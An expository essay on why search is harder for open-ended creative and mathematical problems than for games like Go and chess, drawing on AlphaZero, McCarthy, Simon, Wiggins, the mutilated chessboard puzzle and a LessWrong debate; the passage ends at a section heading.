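# Defining the search space for open-ended creative and mathematical problems, and why it is harder than for games

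## What a search needs, and what games supply ready-made

In computer science, search means solving a problem by generating possible answers and testing them. A program that looks for a good chess move by trying out continuations is searching, and so is one that looks for a proof by applying one rule of inference after another. Some of the best-known results come from board games, where programs that combine search with machine learning play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go better than any human. Mathematicians, composers, novelists and philosophers also look for things among a great many possibilities, but nobody has written down a set of candidates and a score for good theorems or good novels that would be as useful to a program as the rules of Go are.

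Researchers disagree about why open-ended creative and mathematical problems are harder to search than games. Some attribute the difficulty to choosing the search space, others to the lack of a score. Still others argue that training on human work already supplies much of what was missing, or that having a fixed goal is itself the mistake. Judging between these views requires knowing what a search consists of and which of its parts a game provides.

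### The parts of a search problem

*Adversarial Search*, a university lecture by Kauchak (2016), defines a search problem by three things: a starting state, a function that gives the next states reachable from any state, and a test for whether a state is a goal. The starting state and the permitted moves determine the search space, which is the set of candidates the procedure can reach. The candidates also need a representation, such as moves on a board, symbols, lines of code, or notes on a stave. The choice of representation affects whether a candidate is a few steps from the start or millions.

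Besides these three, a search should have an objective, which is a rule for scoring and ranking candidates. A goal test is the crudest kind of objective because it gives only two scores.

In theory, even a crude test can make a problem well-defined. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, worked this out in 1952 and published it in 1956. *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (McCarthy, 1983), a reissue of that paper with a later commentary, calls a problem well-defined if there is a test that confirms a correct solution in a finite number of steps. Given a wrong solution, the test may report failure or run forever. The test can be anything a computer program could carry out, since a Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a program. Solving a well-defined problem then means running a function backwards. If f(n) is the test's verdict on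 candidate number n, and r is the desired verdict, the task is to find an n for which f(n) = r.

McCarthy gave a method that solves every such problem that has a solution. A machine numbers the candidates and tests them. Because the test may never halt on some candidates, the machine runs a few candidates for a few steps, then more candidates for more steps, and so on. It eventually finds a solution if one exists and otherwise runs forever, and no program can tell in every case which will happen. McCarthy knew the method had little practical value, and compared it to hunting for a proof by reading every possible English essay.

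His explanation of the failure is more useful than the method. Such procedures, he wrote, have "no concept of partial success". A test that returns only yes or no can't show whether one candidate is closer to a solution than another. He added that the definition excludes some worthwhile problems, those with more or less satisfactory answers where nobody can decide in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be better. Writing a novel seems to be an example, since no procedure confirms that the last draft was the right one to stop at.

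Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, thought no sharp line separates well structured problems from ill structured ones. His *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) lists characteristics of well structured problems, which a problem may have to a greater or lesser degree, rather than giving a formal definition. The first is a definite criterion for testing solutions, with a mechanical way of applying it. Simon also held that whether a problem is well structured depends partly on the power of the solver. By his criteria, chess is well structured when considered a single move at a time but ill structured over a whole game.

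Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, chose chess as a first project for thinking machines because its rules sharply define both the allowed operations and the goal. He hoped the techniques would carry over to other tasks, including translation, logical deduction and orchestrating a melody. But he noted that solutions to those tasks fall on a continuous range of quality rather than being simply right or wrong.

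But the rules of chess score only a finished game. Under perfect play every position is a win, a draw or a loss, and a program that could calculate which would play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Nim, in which players remove matches from piles, has a formula for this. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, a position is losing under perfect play for the player about to move when every column contains an even number of ones, and winning otherwise. Nobody has such a formula for chess, so Shannon proposed an approximation, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, plus small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. It estimates the final result while the game is still going on, which provides the measure of partial success that McCarthy's enumeration lacked. For decades the strongest chess programs relied on estimates of this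 kind that people had refined largely by hand. Other programs learned their own, some through self-play, but none could compete with the best hand-made ones until 2017.

### The AlphaZero loop

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 after training that began with records of human games. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, and AlphaZero extended the same procedure, with small changes, to chess and shogi. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero. The first paper explains the mechanics in more detail.

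The loop starts with a neural network, which is a large adjustable formula. It takes a board position s and outputs a pair (p, v). The policy p assigns a probability to each possible move, and the value v, a number between −1 and +1, estimates how the game will end for the player to move. At first the network's settings are random, so both outputs are worthless. The policy is a proposal distribution, the term later sections use for the probabilities with which a trained model suggests candidates before they are checked.

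The program needs the rules even to propose moves, because it must know which ones are legal. For chess, the policy has 4,672 slots, one for each combination of a starting square and a kind of movement. For shogi it has 11,259, and for Go 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing. In any given chess position, most slots correspond to illegal moves. The program sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest, so it considers only legal moves.

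AlphaZero's tree search then looks ahead from the current position, running 800 simulations for each move during training. Each simulation walks down a tree of positions, and at every step it takes the move with the highest sum of Q, the average value found so far beyond that move, and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose the policy gives one move a probability of 0.6 and another 0.1. The first move starts with six times the bonus, but after five visits its bonus has fallen to 0.6/6, level with that of the untried move. From then on, the search spreads across both moves unless their Q values favour one of them. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program averages that value into every Q along the path.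 After the last simulation, the program calculates each move's share of the visits. These shares, written π, are usually a much better guide to the right move than the raw policy.

All of this depends on exact simulation. The program uses the rules to compute exactly what position a sequence of moves leads to, so a position twenty moves ahead is as definite as the one on the board, and only its value is uncertain.

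The program then plays whole games against itself, using search to choose the moves for both sides. Each game has to end, which in Go happens when both players pass. AlphaGo Zero also stopped any game that reached 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board. AlphaZero stopped chess and shogi games that ran too long and counted them as draws. When a game is over, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so nobody has to judge how well either side played.

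Even Go needed a small change to its scoring before this worked. Under the Chinese, Japanese and Korean rules, the score is not well-defined if play stops before the players have settled the borders of their territories, which human players sort out between themselves. Silver and colleagues therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives every final position a score. This took away nothing Go players cared about. It is hard to think of a similar change that would make poems scorable without losing something readers care about.

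Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength, because a copy of the program is always about as strong as the program itself. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns very little from the results. AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with its best network so far, and a new network took over only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against that one. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used its latest network. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as learning from the strongest player in the world, itself. That was true by the end of training, but at the start the program played randomly, and an equally weak opponent was enough.

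Last comes retraining. The program has stored, for each position, the visit shares π and the eventual result z. It now adjusts the network's settings, θ, to make the following number small:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises value estimates that differ from the actual result. The second, a sum over all moves a, penalises a policy that differs from the search's output. The third penalises large settings, which helps keep the network from fitting accidents of the data. The improved network makes the search stronger, which produces better games for the next round of training.

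In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of self-play training, and it lost none of the 100 games in their match. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the training games and 64 to train the network on them. Because the rules determine the result of each game, anyone with enough hardware can generate correctly labelled examples. For chess, AlphaZero generated 44 million games.

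Both papers list the knowledge of the game that went into the program. The AlphaGo Zero list is short: the rules, the scoring, the grid shape of the board and its symmetries. The paper presents these as what one would have to replace to learn a different game. For another board game, one could write the replacements in an afternoon. The paper describes its approach as most directly applicable to games where one side's gain is the other's loss and both players see the full state of the game.

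### Counting the candidates

There are far more possible novels than possible games of Go, which seems at first to explain why a novel is harder. The original AlphaGo paper, by Silver, Nham and colleagues (2016), gives chess about 35 legal moves per position over a game of 80 moves, and Go about 250 legal moves per position over a game of 150. A novel might run to 100,000 tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models work with. *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, by Ventura and Brown, gives the usual vocabulary as about 50,000 tokens.

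| Space | Choices at each step | Steps | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 35 | 80 | about 10^124 |
| Go | 250 | 150 | about 10^360 |
| Novel | 50,000 | 100,000 | about 10^469,897 |

The last number is far larger than the other two, but size alone doesn't explain why good paragraphs are harder to search for than good games of Go. Dividing the exponents shows that a short paragraph of 77 tokens already has as many candidates as Go has games, and a single sentence of 27 tokens has as many as chess. A search that can master Go still can't master paragraphs of that length by the same means, because a finished paragraph doesn't come with a score of +1 or −1 as a finished game does.

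A problem with a large search space can also be easy. Writing a text of 100,000 identical tokens is trivial, though the space is the same as for a novel of that length. Nim stays easy however many matches are in the piles, because the binary formula works for any number.

The size of a search space determines whether a program can go through all of it. A program can do so for noughts and crosses, which Ventura and Brown reduce to 765 distinct positions. Computation has also produced a checkers program, Chinook, that cannot lose, although checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Beyond that point the exact figure matters little. Estimates of the number of legal chess positions range from 10^40 in Kauchak's lecture, through Shannon's 10^43, to 10^47 in *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games. These estimates differ by a factor of ten million, but the uncertainty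 doesn't make chess programs play worse. The same textbook puts shogi at 10^71 positions, yet AlphaZero surpassed the best shogi program in less than two hours, sooner than it surpassed Stockfish at chess.

Large search spaces are manageable because a program has to visit only a small part of them. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in a three-day training run, with 1,600 simulations per move, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Even if every training game had reached the limit of 722 moves, the program would have evaluated fewer than six trillion positions, a negligible number compared with the roughly 10^360 possible move sequences in Go. Its policy reduced the number of moves worth trying, and its value estimate reduced how far ahead it had to look. The program could learn both because every game had a result.

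All three spaces can also be defined in a line each. The space for chess is every sequence of legal moves from the opening position, the space for Go is the same with other rules, and the space for novels is every string of 100,000 tokens from a fixed list. Any difficulty with the space of novels must come from something other than defining it, such as the share of candidates that are any good.

### Which parts exist elsewhere

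Formal proofs come closest to games. They are written in a language so strict that a program can check each step, and McCarthy treated a formal theory as just a decidable test of whether a given text proves a given statement. *The Mathematical Game* (Pierre, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2023) searches for proofs with algorithms taken from game programs. The search works backwards from the theorem. To prove a statement, it needs only one available proposition that yields the statement, but it must also prove all of that proposition's hypotheses. The tree therefore alternates between points where one success is enough and points where everything has to succeed, much as a chess player needs one good move but must have an answer to every reply.

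A position in Go offers at most 362 moves, whereas a point in a proof tree can have infinitely many, because there is no limit to the expressions that can be substituted for a variable. In one experiment, Pierre and colleagues let a neural network pick a few moves at each point and ignored the rest. Searching two levels deep on 200 theorems, they proved 78 when they kept two moves at each point and 117 when they kept nine. Many of the proofs therefore used moves that the network had ranked below its top two.

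Human mathematics fits the model even less well, because a problem sometimes calls for a concept the solver does not yet have. Asvin G., in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, points out that chess has a fixed language of legal moves and that no single position calls for a new concept. One mathematical example is whether dominoes can cover the 62 squares left after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. Trying arrangements teaches almost nothing, since each failure rules out only one. But colouring the squares in the usual way shows that the dominoes cannot cover them, because every domino covers one square of each colour and the board now has 32 of one and 30 of the other. Colouring is not a way to place a domino, so a solver who thinks only about placements will not find this argument. That holds even though one could say the argument was in the search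 space all along, since a sufficiently low-level formal language would contain it as some long sequence of permitted steps.

For music, fiction and philosophy the gaps are in other places. The table sets the parts that AlphaZero used against five kinds of problem.

| | Candidates and moves | Exact simulation | Certain end | Undisputed result | Matching opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | At most 362 moves per position | Yes | Yes, with a cap of 722 moves | Yes | Yes, a copy of the program |
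| Formal proof | Inference steps, possibly infinitely many at one point | Yes | Only if the search succeeds | Yes for whether the proof is correct; no for whether the theorem is worth having | None built in |
| Fugue | Notes in several voices | Of the notes, yes; of how they strike a listener, no | By choice of length | Textbook rules of counterpoint are checkable; merit is not | None |
| Novel | Strings of tokens | Of the text, yes; of a reader's response, no | By choice of length | None | None |
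| Philosophical argument | Sentences, or steps in a logic | Of the text, yes; of the objections it will meet, no | None, since a reply is always possible | Validity is checkable after translation into a logic; the truth of the premises is not | Critics, but no rule for who won |

Some of what games supply is easy to provide for a novel. Appending a word to a manuscript has a definite result, so the text is as easy to simulate as a Go board. A fixed length can end the novel, just as an arbitrary limit ends a Go game at move 722. An undisputed result is harder to supply, because an arbitrary rule for winning would not measure a novel's quality. If the novel with the most semicolons won, a program would learn to add semicolons whether or not they improved the writing. A useful opponent also depends on a rule for who won. Two copies of a program can take turns writing chapters, but without such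 a rule neither copy learns anything from it.

Read that way, the table supports the view that the objective is to blame. This is partly because of how it is set up. It lists "strings of tokens" as the candidates for the novel, but does not cover whether it is sensible to search among them.

### Weights and outputs

A program that learns involves two different spaces, and arguments about creativity often confuse the two. The first is weight space. A network's weights are a long list of numbers, and every possible list is a point in that space. The smaller AlphaGo Zero network has roughly 23 million weights, calculated from the layer sizes that Silver and colleagues give. The second is the space of outputs the network can produce, which are moves, and through them games, for a Go network and texts for a language model.

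A loss function computes the number that a training procedure is meant to reduce, such as l in the loop above. The procedure calculates the loss from the current weights and a batch of examples, works out which direction to move each weight to lower it, and shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. AlphaZero's training repeated this 700,000 times for each game. This method, gradient descent, requires values that can change by very small amounts. Weights can, but Go moves and words can't, since there is nothing a thousandth of the way from "sea" to "ship". Training therefore adjusts the weights directly and the outputs only indirectly, as the new weights change the probabilities the network assigns and so which moves or sentences it produces.

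AlphaGo Zero's ratings show how much searching among outputs can add to a network whose weights are already trained. Go ratings, like chess ratings, use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. The larger network was rated 3,055 when it played the move it gave the highest probability, without looking ahead, and 5,185 when it used tree search. The weights and the loss used to train them were the same in both cases, so the entire 2,130-point difference came from searching among outputs after training.

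A low loss also does not guarantee a good result on the objective. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on records of human games. They used nearly the same loss formula, but with the human expert's move in place of the search's recommendation, so the loss measured agreement with people rather than skill at winning. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one, naming the expert's move in 60.4% of test positions, but it was the weaker player. The self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play.

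Language models are in the same position as that second network. They assign a probability to each next token given the ones before, and the usual loss is low when they gave high probability to the tokens that human authors wrote. A computer can calculate this loss exactly for any text, but it measures how well the model's weights fit books that already exist. Novel writing has therefore had a loss function for training for years, but that loss does not score a new novel. In AlphaZero, the result z connects the space of outputs to the space of weights. The rules score each finished game, and training uses that score in the loss to update the weights. A program could sample novels, search among them and retrain on the ones it kept, but someone would first have to decide what number to use in place of z.

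## The view that choosing the space is the main difficulty

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that exploit growing computing power end up well ahead of the alternatives. One commenter on a link to the essay on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and reasoning, objected that talk of search makes sense only once there is a space to search. The commenter wrote that board positions and network weights are trivial to define, but that even defining the space becomes very involved for abstract mathematics, philosophy, or music and literature as good as the best human work.

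Taken literally, this is wrong about novels, whose space can be defined in one line. Later in the exchange, the commenter made a better claim, that the easiest definitions are also the least helpful. For example, a toy programming language with eight commands can express any computation, and its programs are easy to list. There are 8 of length one, 64 of length two and about 2 × 10^90 of length 100. That endless list may include a program that gives the best possible diagnosis for any set of symptoms, but nobody would try to find it by searching the list.

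The commenter pictured the useful programs as a region with a very convoluted boundary inside the space of all programs. A learning system can approximate that boundary only as well as someone has expressed it in a loss function. But as another commenter pointed out, a rule that separates good programs from bad ones is an objective, so this part of the complaint isn't really about the space. The remark about easy definitions is about the space, and a simple ratio makes it precise.

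### The density of good solutions

Let B be the set of all candidates and G the set of good ones. The density of good solutions is d = |G|/|B|. Ventura and Brown use this ratio to argue against searching directly for creative works. Their first example is three-letter words. There are 26³ = 17,576 three-letter strings, and 1,340 of them are in the Scrabble dictionary, so d is about 0.076. A program that draws strings at random has a 0.924^h chance of finding no words in h draws, which is about 2% for 50 draws.

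Only about 0.001 of five-letter strings are words (12,972 of 11,881,376), and each further word multiplies that fraction by about 0.001 again. Suppose two programs have the same objective, to find a usable phrase made of three five-letter words, and the same phrases count as usable for both. If one triple of words in a thousand is usable (an invented figure), a program that draws whole words from a dictionary needs about a thousand attempts. A program that draws 15 letters needs about 770 billion, because it must also hit three real words. At a million attempts a second, the first program takes a thousandth of a second and the second takes about nine days.

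Ventura and Brown extend the calculation to the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book with 410 pages, 40 lines to a page and 80 characters to a line. They count a book as good if it contains only real words, in any order, and still estimate the fraction of good books at 10^−655,980. A program that writes in words instead of letters produces only books that meet this standard. Nearly all of them are still gibberish, so the better representation removes only one kind of failure. It also excludes some worthwhile books, because a program restricted to a dictionary can't write "Jabberwocky".

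The density of solutions predicts how many attempts a search needs only when the search is unguided. Drawing three letters at random takes about 13 attempts on average to find a word, whereas going alphabetically from "aaa" reaches "aah" on the eighth. AlphaZero improves on random play by a far larger factor because its network learns which moves to propose. A search can therefore succeed in a low-density space, but its success depends on how well it is guided.

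Attributing the difficulty to the space alone is also circular, because nobody can calculate d without saying which candidates belong to G. For books, Ventura and Brown had to rely on the dictionary because nobody can count the good novels. Still, some choices of representation help under almost any objective a reader would accept. Switching from letters to words, for example, requires no theory of what makes a novel good.

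As a remedy, Ventura and Brown propose searching for short programs that produce works, instead of searching for the works themselves. They would count a work as trivial if a short program can produce it quickly, as random if only a long program can produce it, and as interesting if short programs can produce it but all take a long time to run. There are far fewer short programs than long books, so the space may be small enough to search. But no program can calculate these measures in general, and Ventura and Brown don't estimate how many short programs produce anything worth reading. Their proposal also means searching the space of programs again, which was the LessWrong commenter's example of an easy but useless definition.

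### The mutilated chessboard

Some search spaces contain no solutions, so guiding the search doesn't help. Asvin G.'s chessboard with two opposite corners missing is an example. A domino can lie on the remaining 62 squares in 108 ways, and covering them would take 31 dominoes, so there are about 10^27 sets of placements to try. All of them fail. The solver needs a proof that they all fail, which can't be found by searching a space that contains only sets of placements.

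The colouring argument is that proof, and it also works with numbers instead of colours. A square is even or odd according to the sum of its row and column numbers, so every domino covers one even square and one odd square. The missing corners, (1, 1) and (8, 8), are both even, which leaves 30 even squares and 32 odd ones, so dominoes cannot cover the board. The same argument works for any board with an even number of rows and columns, however large.

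Failed placements can still help the solver, however. The board has only 30 even squares, so at most 30 dominoes fit. Whenever 30 do fit, the two leftover squares are both odd and therefore never share an edge. A solver who compares where the leftover squares lie may notice this pattern, while one who notes only that two squares remained learns nothing new from repeated failures.

Asvin G. describes Leonhard Euler's solution of the Königsberg bridge problem in these terms. The city had seven bridges joining four pieces of land, and people had failed to find a walk that crossed each exactly once. Euler saw that a walker who enters a piece of land must also leave it, so every piece except the start and the end of the walk needs an even number of bridges. In Königsberg, one piece had five bridges and the other three had three each. Counting the bridges at each piece of land therefore settles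 the question for this city and for any other.

The chessboard puzzle can also be solved without colouring the squares. DRMacIver (2018) quotes the mathematician N. S. Mendelsohn, who gave two proofs and recalled that colouring had not occurred to him when he first saw the puzzle. One way to do without colours is to count the dominoes that cross from each row to the next. The top row has seven squares, and horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. They leave an odd number of that row's eight squares free, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must also extend into the third row, and so on across all seven boundaries. The sum of seven odd numbers is odd, so the number of vertical dominoes is odd. By the same argument on the columns, the number of horizontal dominoes is also odd. The total must therefore be even,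 but covering the board takes 31 dominoes.

A solver therefore has to describe the problem in terms other than placements, but more than one such description works, which makes a suitable one somewhat easier to find.

### Concepts that prune and concepts that add moves

Asvin G. defines a concept as anything that reshapes a search. Implicit concepts, one of two kinds, change the order in which a solver tries the available moves. AlphaGo's policy is a collection of such concepts because it makes some legal moves more likely and others less likely, without adding any. A chess player's notion of a "bad bishop" works the same way. Players learn such notions between games, over hundreds or thousands of them, and the notions they already have are at least roughly enough for any single position.

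An explicit concept gives a solver new moves. Once Euler had the idea of counting the bridges at each piece of land, a solver could use those counts instead of only trying routes. Our way of writing numbers is another example. To test whether 4,827 is divisible by 3, we can add its digits to get 21, then add the digits of 21 to get 3, which shows that it is. Roman numerals offer no such shortcut, and someone who used only Roman numerals would be unlikely to discover the rule by looking at examples.

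The contrast with chess depends partly on the choice of examples. The chessboard and bridges problems are both impossible, so trying candidates can never succeed. In chess, there is always a move to find, because some legal move is at least as good as the rest. A child could cover a complete chessboard by placing dominoes, without any new concept. Asvin G.'s point therefore applies most strongly to proofs that something can't be done. Positional notation and Descartes's use of coordinates in geometry mainly made tasks that were already possible much faster.

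The essay, which he revised in 2026, also claims that existing AI systems cannot introduce a concept while working on a single problem, because their concepts are fixed during that time. This seems hasty for language models. A model's weights do stay fixed while it answers, but it can write down a definition and use it later in the same answer, much as a mathematician does on paper. Judging whether such definitions are ever as good as Euler's requires looking at what the systems produce, because it can't be inferred from their fixed weights.

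### Would a larger space already contain the concept?

An obvious reply to Asvin G. is to search a larger space, using a language that can already express the colouring argument. The mutilated chessboard is an unusually good test of this reply because automated reasoning researchers have used it as a challenge for decades.

McCarthy (1964) noted that the mutilated checkerboard puzzle is easy to state in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties. But the usual proof does not readily translate into that language, and he conjectured that the problem would be very difficult for programs. In *The Mutilated Checkerboard in Set Theory*, McCarthy (2001) restated the puzzle in a richer language, where the board is a set of pairs of numbers and a proof can refer directly to how many members a set has. He knew of no system at the time that would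 accept either his statement or his proof.

Other researchers have worked with a much poorer language, which has one true-or-false variable for each possible placement and conditions that require every square to be covered exactly once. A program then reasons by resolution, a rule that combines "p or q" with "not p or r" to give "q or r", until it reaches a contradiction. In this encoding, the length of every resolution proof that the board cannot be covered grows exponentially with the board's width. This supports Asvin G.'s view rather strongly. Even a policy that chose the right step every time would have to write out an exponentially long proof, so no concept that only prunes the search could make the proof practical on large boards.

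Extended resolution adds one kind of move, which lets a program introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a combination of old ones and then reason with it like any other. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) describes a solver that produces proofs of this kind. The solver's straightforward methods still scaled exponentially on the chessboard. A better method worked without using colours or reformulating the puzzle. It went through the board column by column, working out which dominoes could stick out from one column into the next and discarding the details of how the vertical ones lay.

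*Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) goes further by adding definitions for arithmetic modulo 3, which keeps only the remainder after division by three, and by proving general lemmas once and reusing them. One version handled boards up to 318 squares wide before the formula and proof together reached a million clauses (individual conditions). Another handled boards more than 1,000 squares wide.

A larger space therefore partly answers Asvin G.'s claim that the current vocabulary sometimes cannot express the computation a solver needs. Something close to this is true for resolution on large boards, where the shortest proof is too long to write. But if defining a new term is itself one of the moves, a fixed language can express useful definitions that nobody has thought of yet, and inventing a concept becomes a step in an ordinary search.

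Such steps are hard to search because there are so many of them. For the 8 × 8 board, with 108 variables, there are 23,112 possible first definitions of the simplest kind, which join two variables with "and" and may negate either. There are more than 10^43 sequences of ten such definitions, even if none builds on an earlier one. Most of them are surely useless. People had chosen the columns and the modular arithmetic, so these programs did not have to find them among the alternatives. The part of Asvin G.'s argument that still holds is that useful definitions exist in the larger space but are extremely rare.

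Some recent work automates part of the choice. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes an automated process that tailors solvers to particular families of problems. The baseline solver solved two of five test versions of the mutilated chessboard. A specialised solver that used the checkerboard pattern and stored partial coverings it had found to be dead ends solved three, and one built for a different proof format solved one. Five cases are too few to conclude much from. The checkerboard pattern had also long been the textbook solution, so its appearance in the solver is not evidence that the process invented a concept.

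### Exploring a space and changing it

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, draws a similar distinction for creativity in general. She describes creativity as finding new things in a conceptual space, whose rules determine what belongs to it. Exploratory creativity works within the rules, and transformational creativity changes them. (A third type combines ideas from different fields.) In *Three Types of Creativity*, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy gives Bach's preludes and fugues as an example of exploration and Schoenberg's atonal music as an example of transformation. His mathematical example of transformation is the square root of minus one, which became possible in the sixteenth century when mathematicians dropped the rule that no square is negative. He also reports Boden's belief that exploration accounts for 97% of human creativity. He doesn't show how the number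 was calculated, so it is probably best read as "nearly all".

Whether work counts as exploration can depend on what one takes the space to contain. *Three Types of Creativity* treats the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, as exploration, because the four axioms that define a group stayed the same through 150 years of work. But mathematicians invented a great deal of new theory to complete the classification. They were exploring a space of groups while repeatedly adding moves to the space of arguments about groups.

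Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, tried to remove this kind of ambiguity by turning Boden's account into a formal one. Its main parts are:

- U, the universe of all possible concepts, finished or partial
- R, the rules that select a conceptual space C from U, by saying what counts as a chorale, say, or a proof
- T, the traversal strategy, by which a particular creator gets from some concepts to others
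- E, the evaluation, which says how good a concept is

An expert organist can harmonise a tune in the style of Bach at first sight, while a student struggles to do the same. The two share R but differ in T.

Boden did not distinguish R from T, so she could not describe the case in which a concept belongs to C but the creator's T never reaches it. Wiggins calls the failure to find anything good "uninspiration" and distinguishes several kinds. In conceptual uninspiration, C contains nothing that E values, so somebody has to change R or E. In generative uninspiration, C may contain good concepts but T does not reach them, and the usual remedy is to change T.

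This distinction helps with the LessWrong objection. A solver who considers only domino placements shows conceptual uninspiration, because none of those placements is a proof. A program that writes strings of tokens shows at worst generative uninspiration, because its space contains every novel of the right length. The objection is correct that such a program would need more than the definition of its space, but it needs a better way of searching that space, so "defining the space" is a misleading name for the difficulty in the case of novels.

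The paper also makes transformational creativity less mysterious by treating it as exploratory creativity one level up. Rules are text in some language, so a creator can search among sets of rules as among any other candidates. A new set of rules counts as valuable if it lets the creator reach at least one new concept that is valuable according to E. Transformation need not be more impressive than exploration, since a change of rules might admit a single dull piece, while a search under the old rules might turn up a masterpiece.

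Searching over sets of rules requires more evaluation, though, because the program has to search under each set to judge it. If it tries a thousand sets with a thousand attempts under each, it must use E to evaluate a million works. Wiggins says almost nothing about what E contains, and writes that the question "can safely be left for another time". That is reasonable for a framework, but a working program would need the contents of E most.

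His best example is a case where E, the standard for judging results, was easy to find. When the chemist August Kekulé proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, he broke the rule that carbon atoms form chains. Chemists could still judge the new structure by whether it explained the chemical data. The first listeners to atonal music had no comparable standard independent of the rules Schoenberg had dropped. *A Framework for Description, Analysis and Comparison of Creative Systems* (Wiggins, 2019) describes the development of art music from the 10th to the 20th century in terms of such rule changes. But describing a change of rules after composers have made it is much easier than finding the next change worth making.

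### Assembling the space along the way

Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* argues that solvers don't need the right space in advance because they build it as they work, and that programs can do the same with familiar methods.

Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. Nobody could list every structure, material and method of working that the architect might consider, and Simon's own attempt includes geodesic domes, camel hides and ice. But the architect never needs the whole list. When starting on the house, the architect recalls a few things to settle early, such as the number of storeys. When designing the heating, the architect recalls the possible fuels and the requirement to keep the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. At any given moment the architect is working on a fairly well structured problem, which keeps changing as the architect recalls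 new things from memory.

Simon took this account from Walter Reitman's study of a composer who thought aloud while writing a fugue. The only real constraint at the start was that the result should be a fugue. The composer then divided the fugue into exposition, development and conclusion, divided the exposition into thematic material and countermaterial, and so on. Simon found the same pattern in a description of how the British navy designed a battleship, where some fourteen departments took the place of one person's memory.

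Simon applied the idea to proofs as well. Someone looking for a proof in a formal logic may reason about the logic from outside, borrow from another proof by analogy, or use a table of truth values as a model. He pointed out that a problem that takes too much computation in its original space may be easy for a solver who can use knowledge from another space. The mutilated chessboard fits this description, so Simon could accept the example and still deny that it calls for a new kind of mechanism.

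He also did not think it would help to put all the relevant knowledge into the space at the beginning, because a solver that can attend to only a few things at a time would still have to find the right ones when it needed them. The same is true of the larger spaces of the chessboard provers, where a useful definition may be available from the start and still not help.

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* repeats an argument that Simon made with Allen Newell against the claim that structuring a problem is the main difficulty. If the claim were true, a person given several problems of the same kind would find only the first one difficult, because the space would be ready for the rest. This is a good test, and its result depends on the problem. Chess positions stay difficult after the first, as Simon and Newell would expect. Mutilated chessboards do not, because anyone who has coloured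 one can solve the next in seconds, so choosing the space is nearly all the difficulty in that puzzle. Novelists mostly find the second novel hard too. Some need a new form for each book, but many keep the form and still struggle, which suggests that choosing the space is not their main problem.

The weak point in Simon's answer is that memory can return only what is in it. He could plausibly reply that solvers assemble the colouring from old parts, since most people who meet the puzzle already know about counting, odd and even numbers, and the pattern on a chessboard. But this does not explain how a solver picks those parts from everything else it remembers. Simon also had no program that could design a house or write a fugue. He acknowledged that existing programs lacked a very large memory of potentially useful information, so his conclusion that no new kinds of mechanism were needed was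 partly a forecast.

His architect starts with no definite criterion for a good house, and retrieves criteria from memory as well as possible designs. The requirement to keep the rooms at 70°F lets the architect reject some designs already on the list, but adds no new ones. Much of what the architect remembers along the way is similar, and is part of the objective rather than the search space.

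## The view that any general space will do and the objective is the difficulty

The LessWrong objection about defining the space came from a commenter called eternal neophyte, and the person who replied thought it missed the real problem. The replier argued that anyone who could define a space containing only useful solutions would have nothing left to solve, so it is better to take a space general enough to contain every solution and let an optimisation method converge on the useful ones. Neural networks can in principle express any computation, so on this view they would leave out great literature only if no computation could produce it. Abstract subjects lack a criterion for the optimiser to satisfy, and the replier blamed the difficulty on these ill-posed problems rather than on search.

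The first step is a little hasty, because many spaces exclude some things without being limited to good ones. The rules of chess, for example, exclude illegal moves from the tree without specifying which legal moves are good. But the reply doesn't depend on this step. Its main claim is that a badly chosen space only slows a search, whereas a program without an objective has no way to check whether it has found anything.

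eternal neophyte answered that if the problems of literature and philosophy were not in some sense ill-posed, "they would also be dead subjects". This doesn't hold for well-posed problems in general. The rules of chess settle what counts as winning, and people still play it. Fermat's last theorem had a precise statement for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it, and failed attempts produced a good deal of new mathematics along the way. Noughts and crosses is closer to a dead subject, but that is because people have solved it.

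Both commenters accept that the criterion is missing, so they disagree mainly about whether that is a defect. eternal neophyte expected any generally intelligent system to cope with vague, partly defined ideas, as people do. Novelists have no written rule for a good novel, yet they often reject drafts. They evidently have some way of judging them, though not in a form that anyone can give to a program.

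### Sutton's case for search and learning

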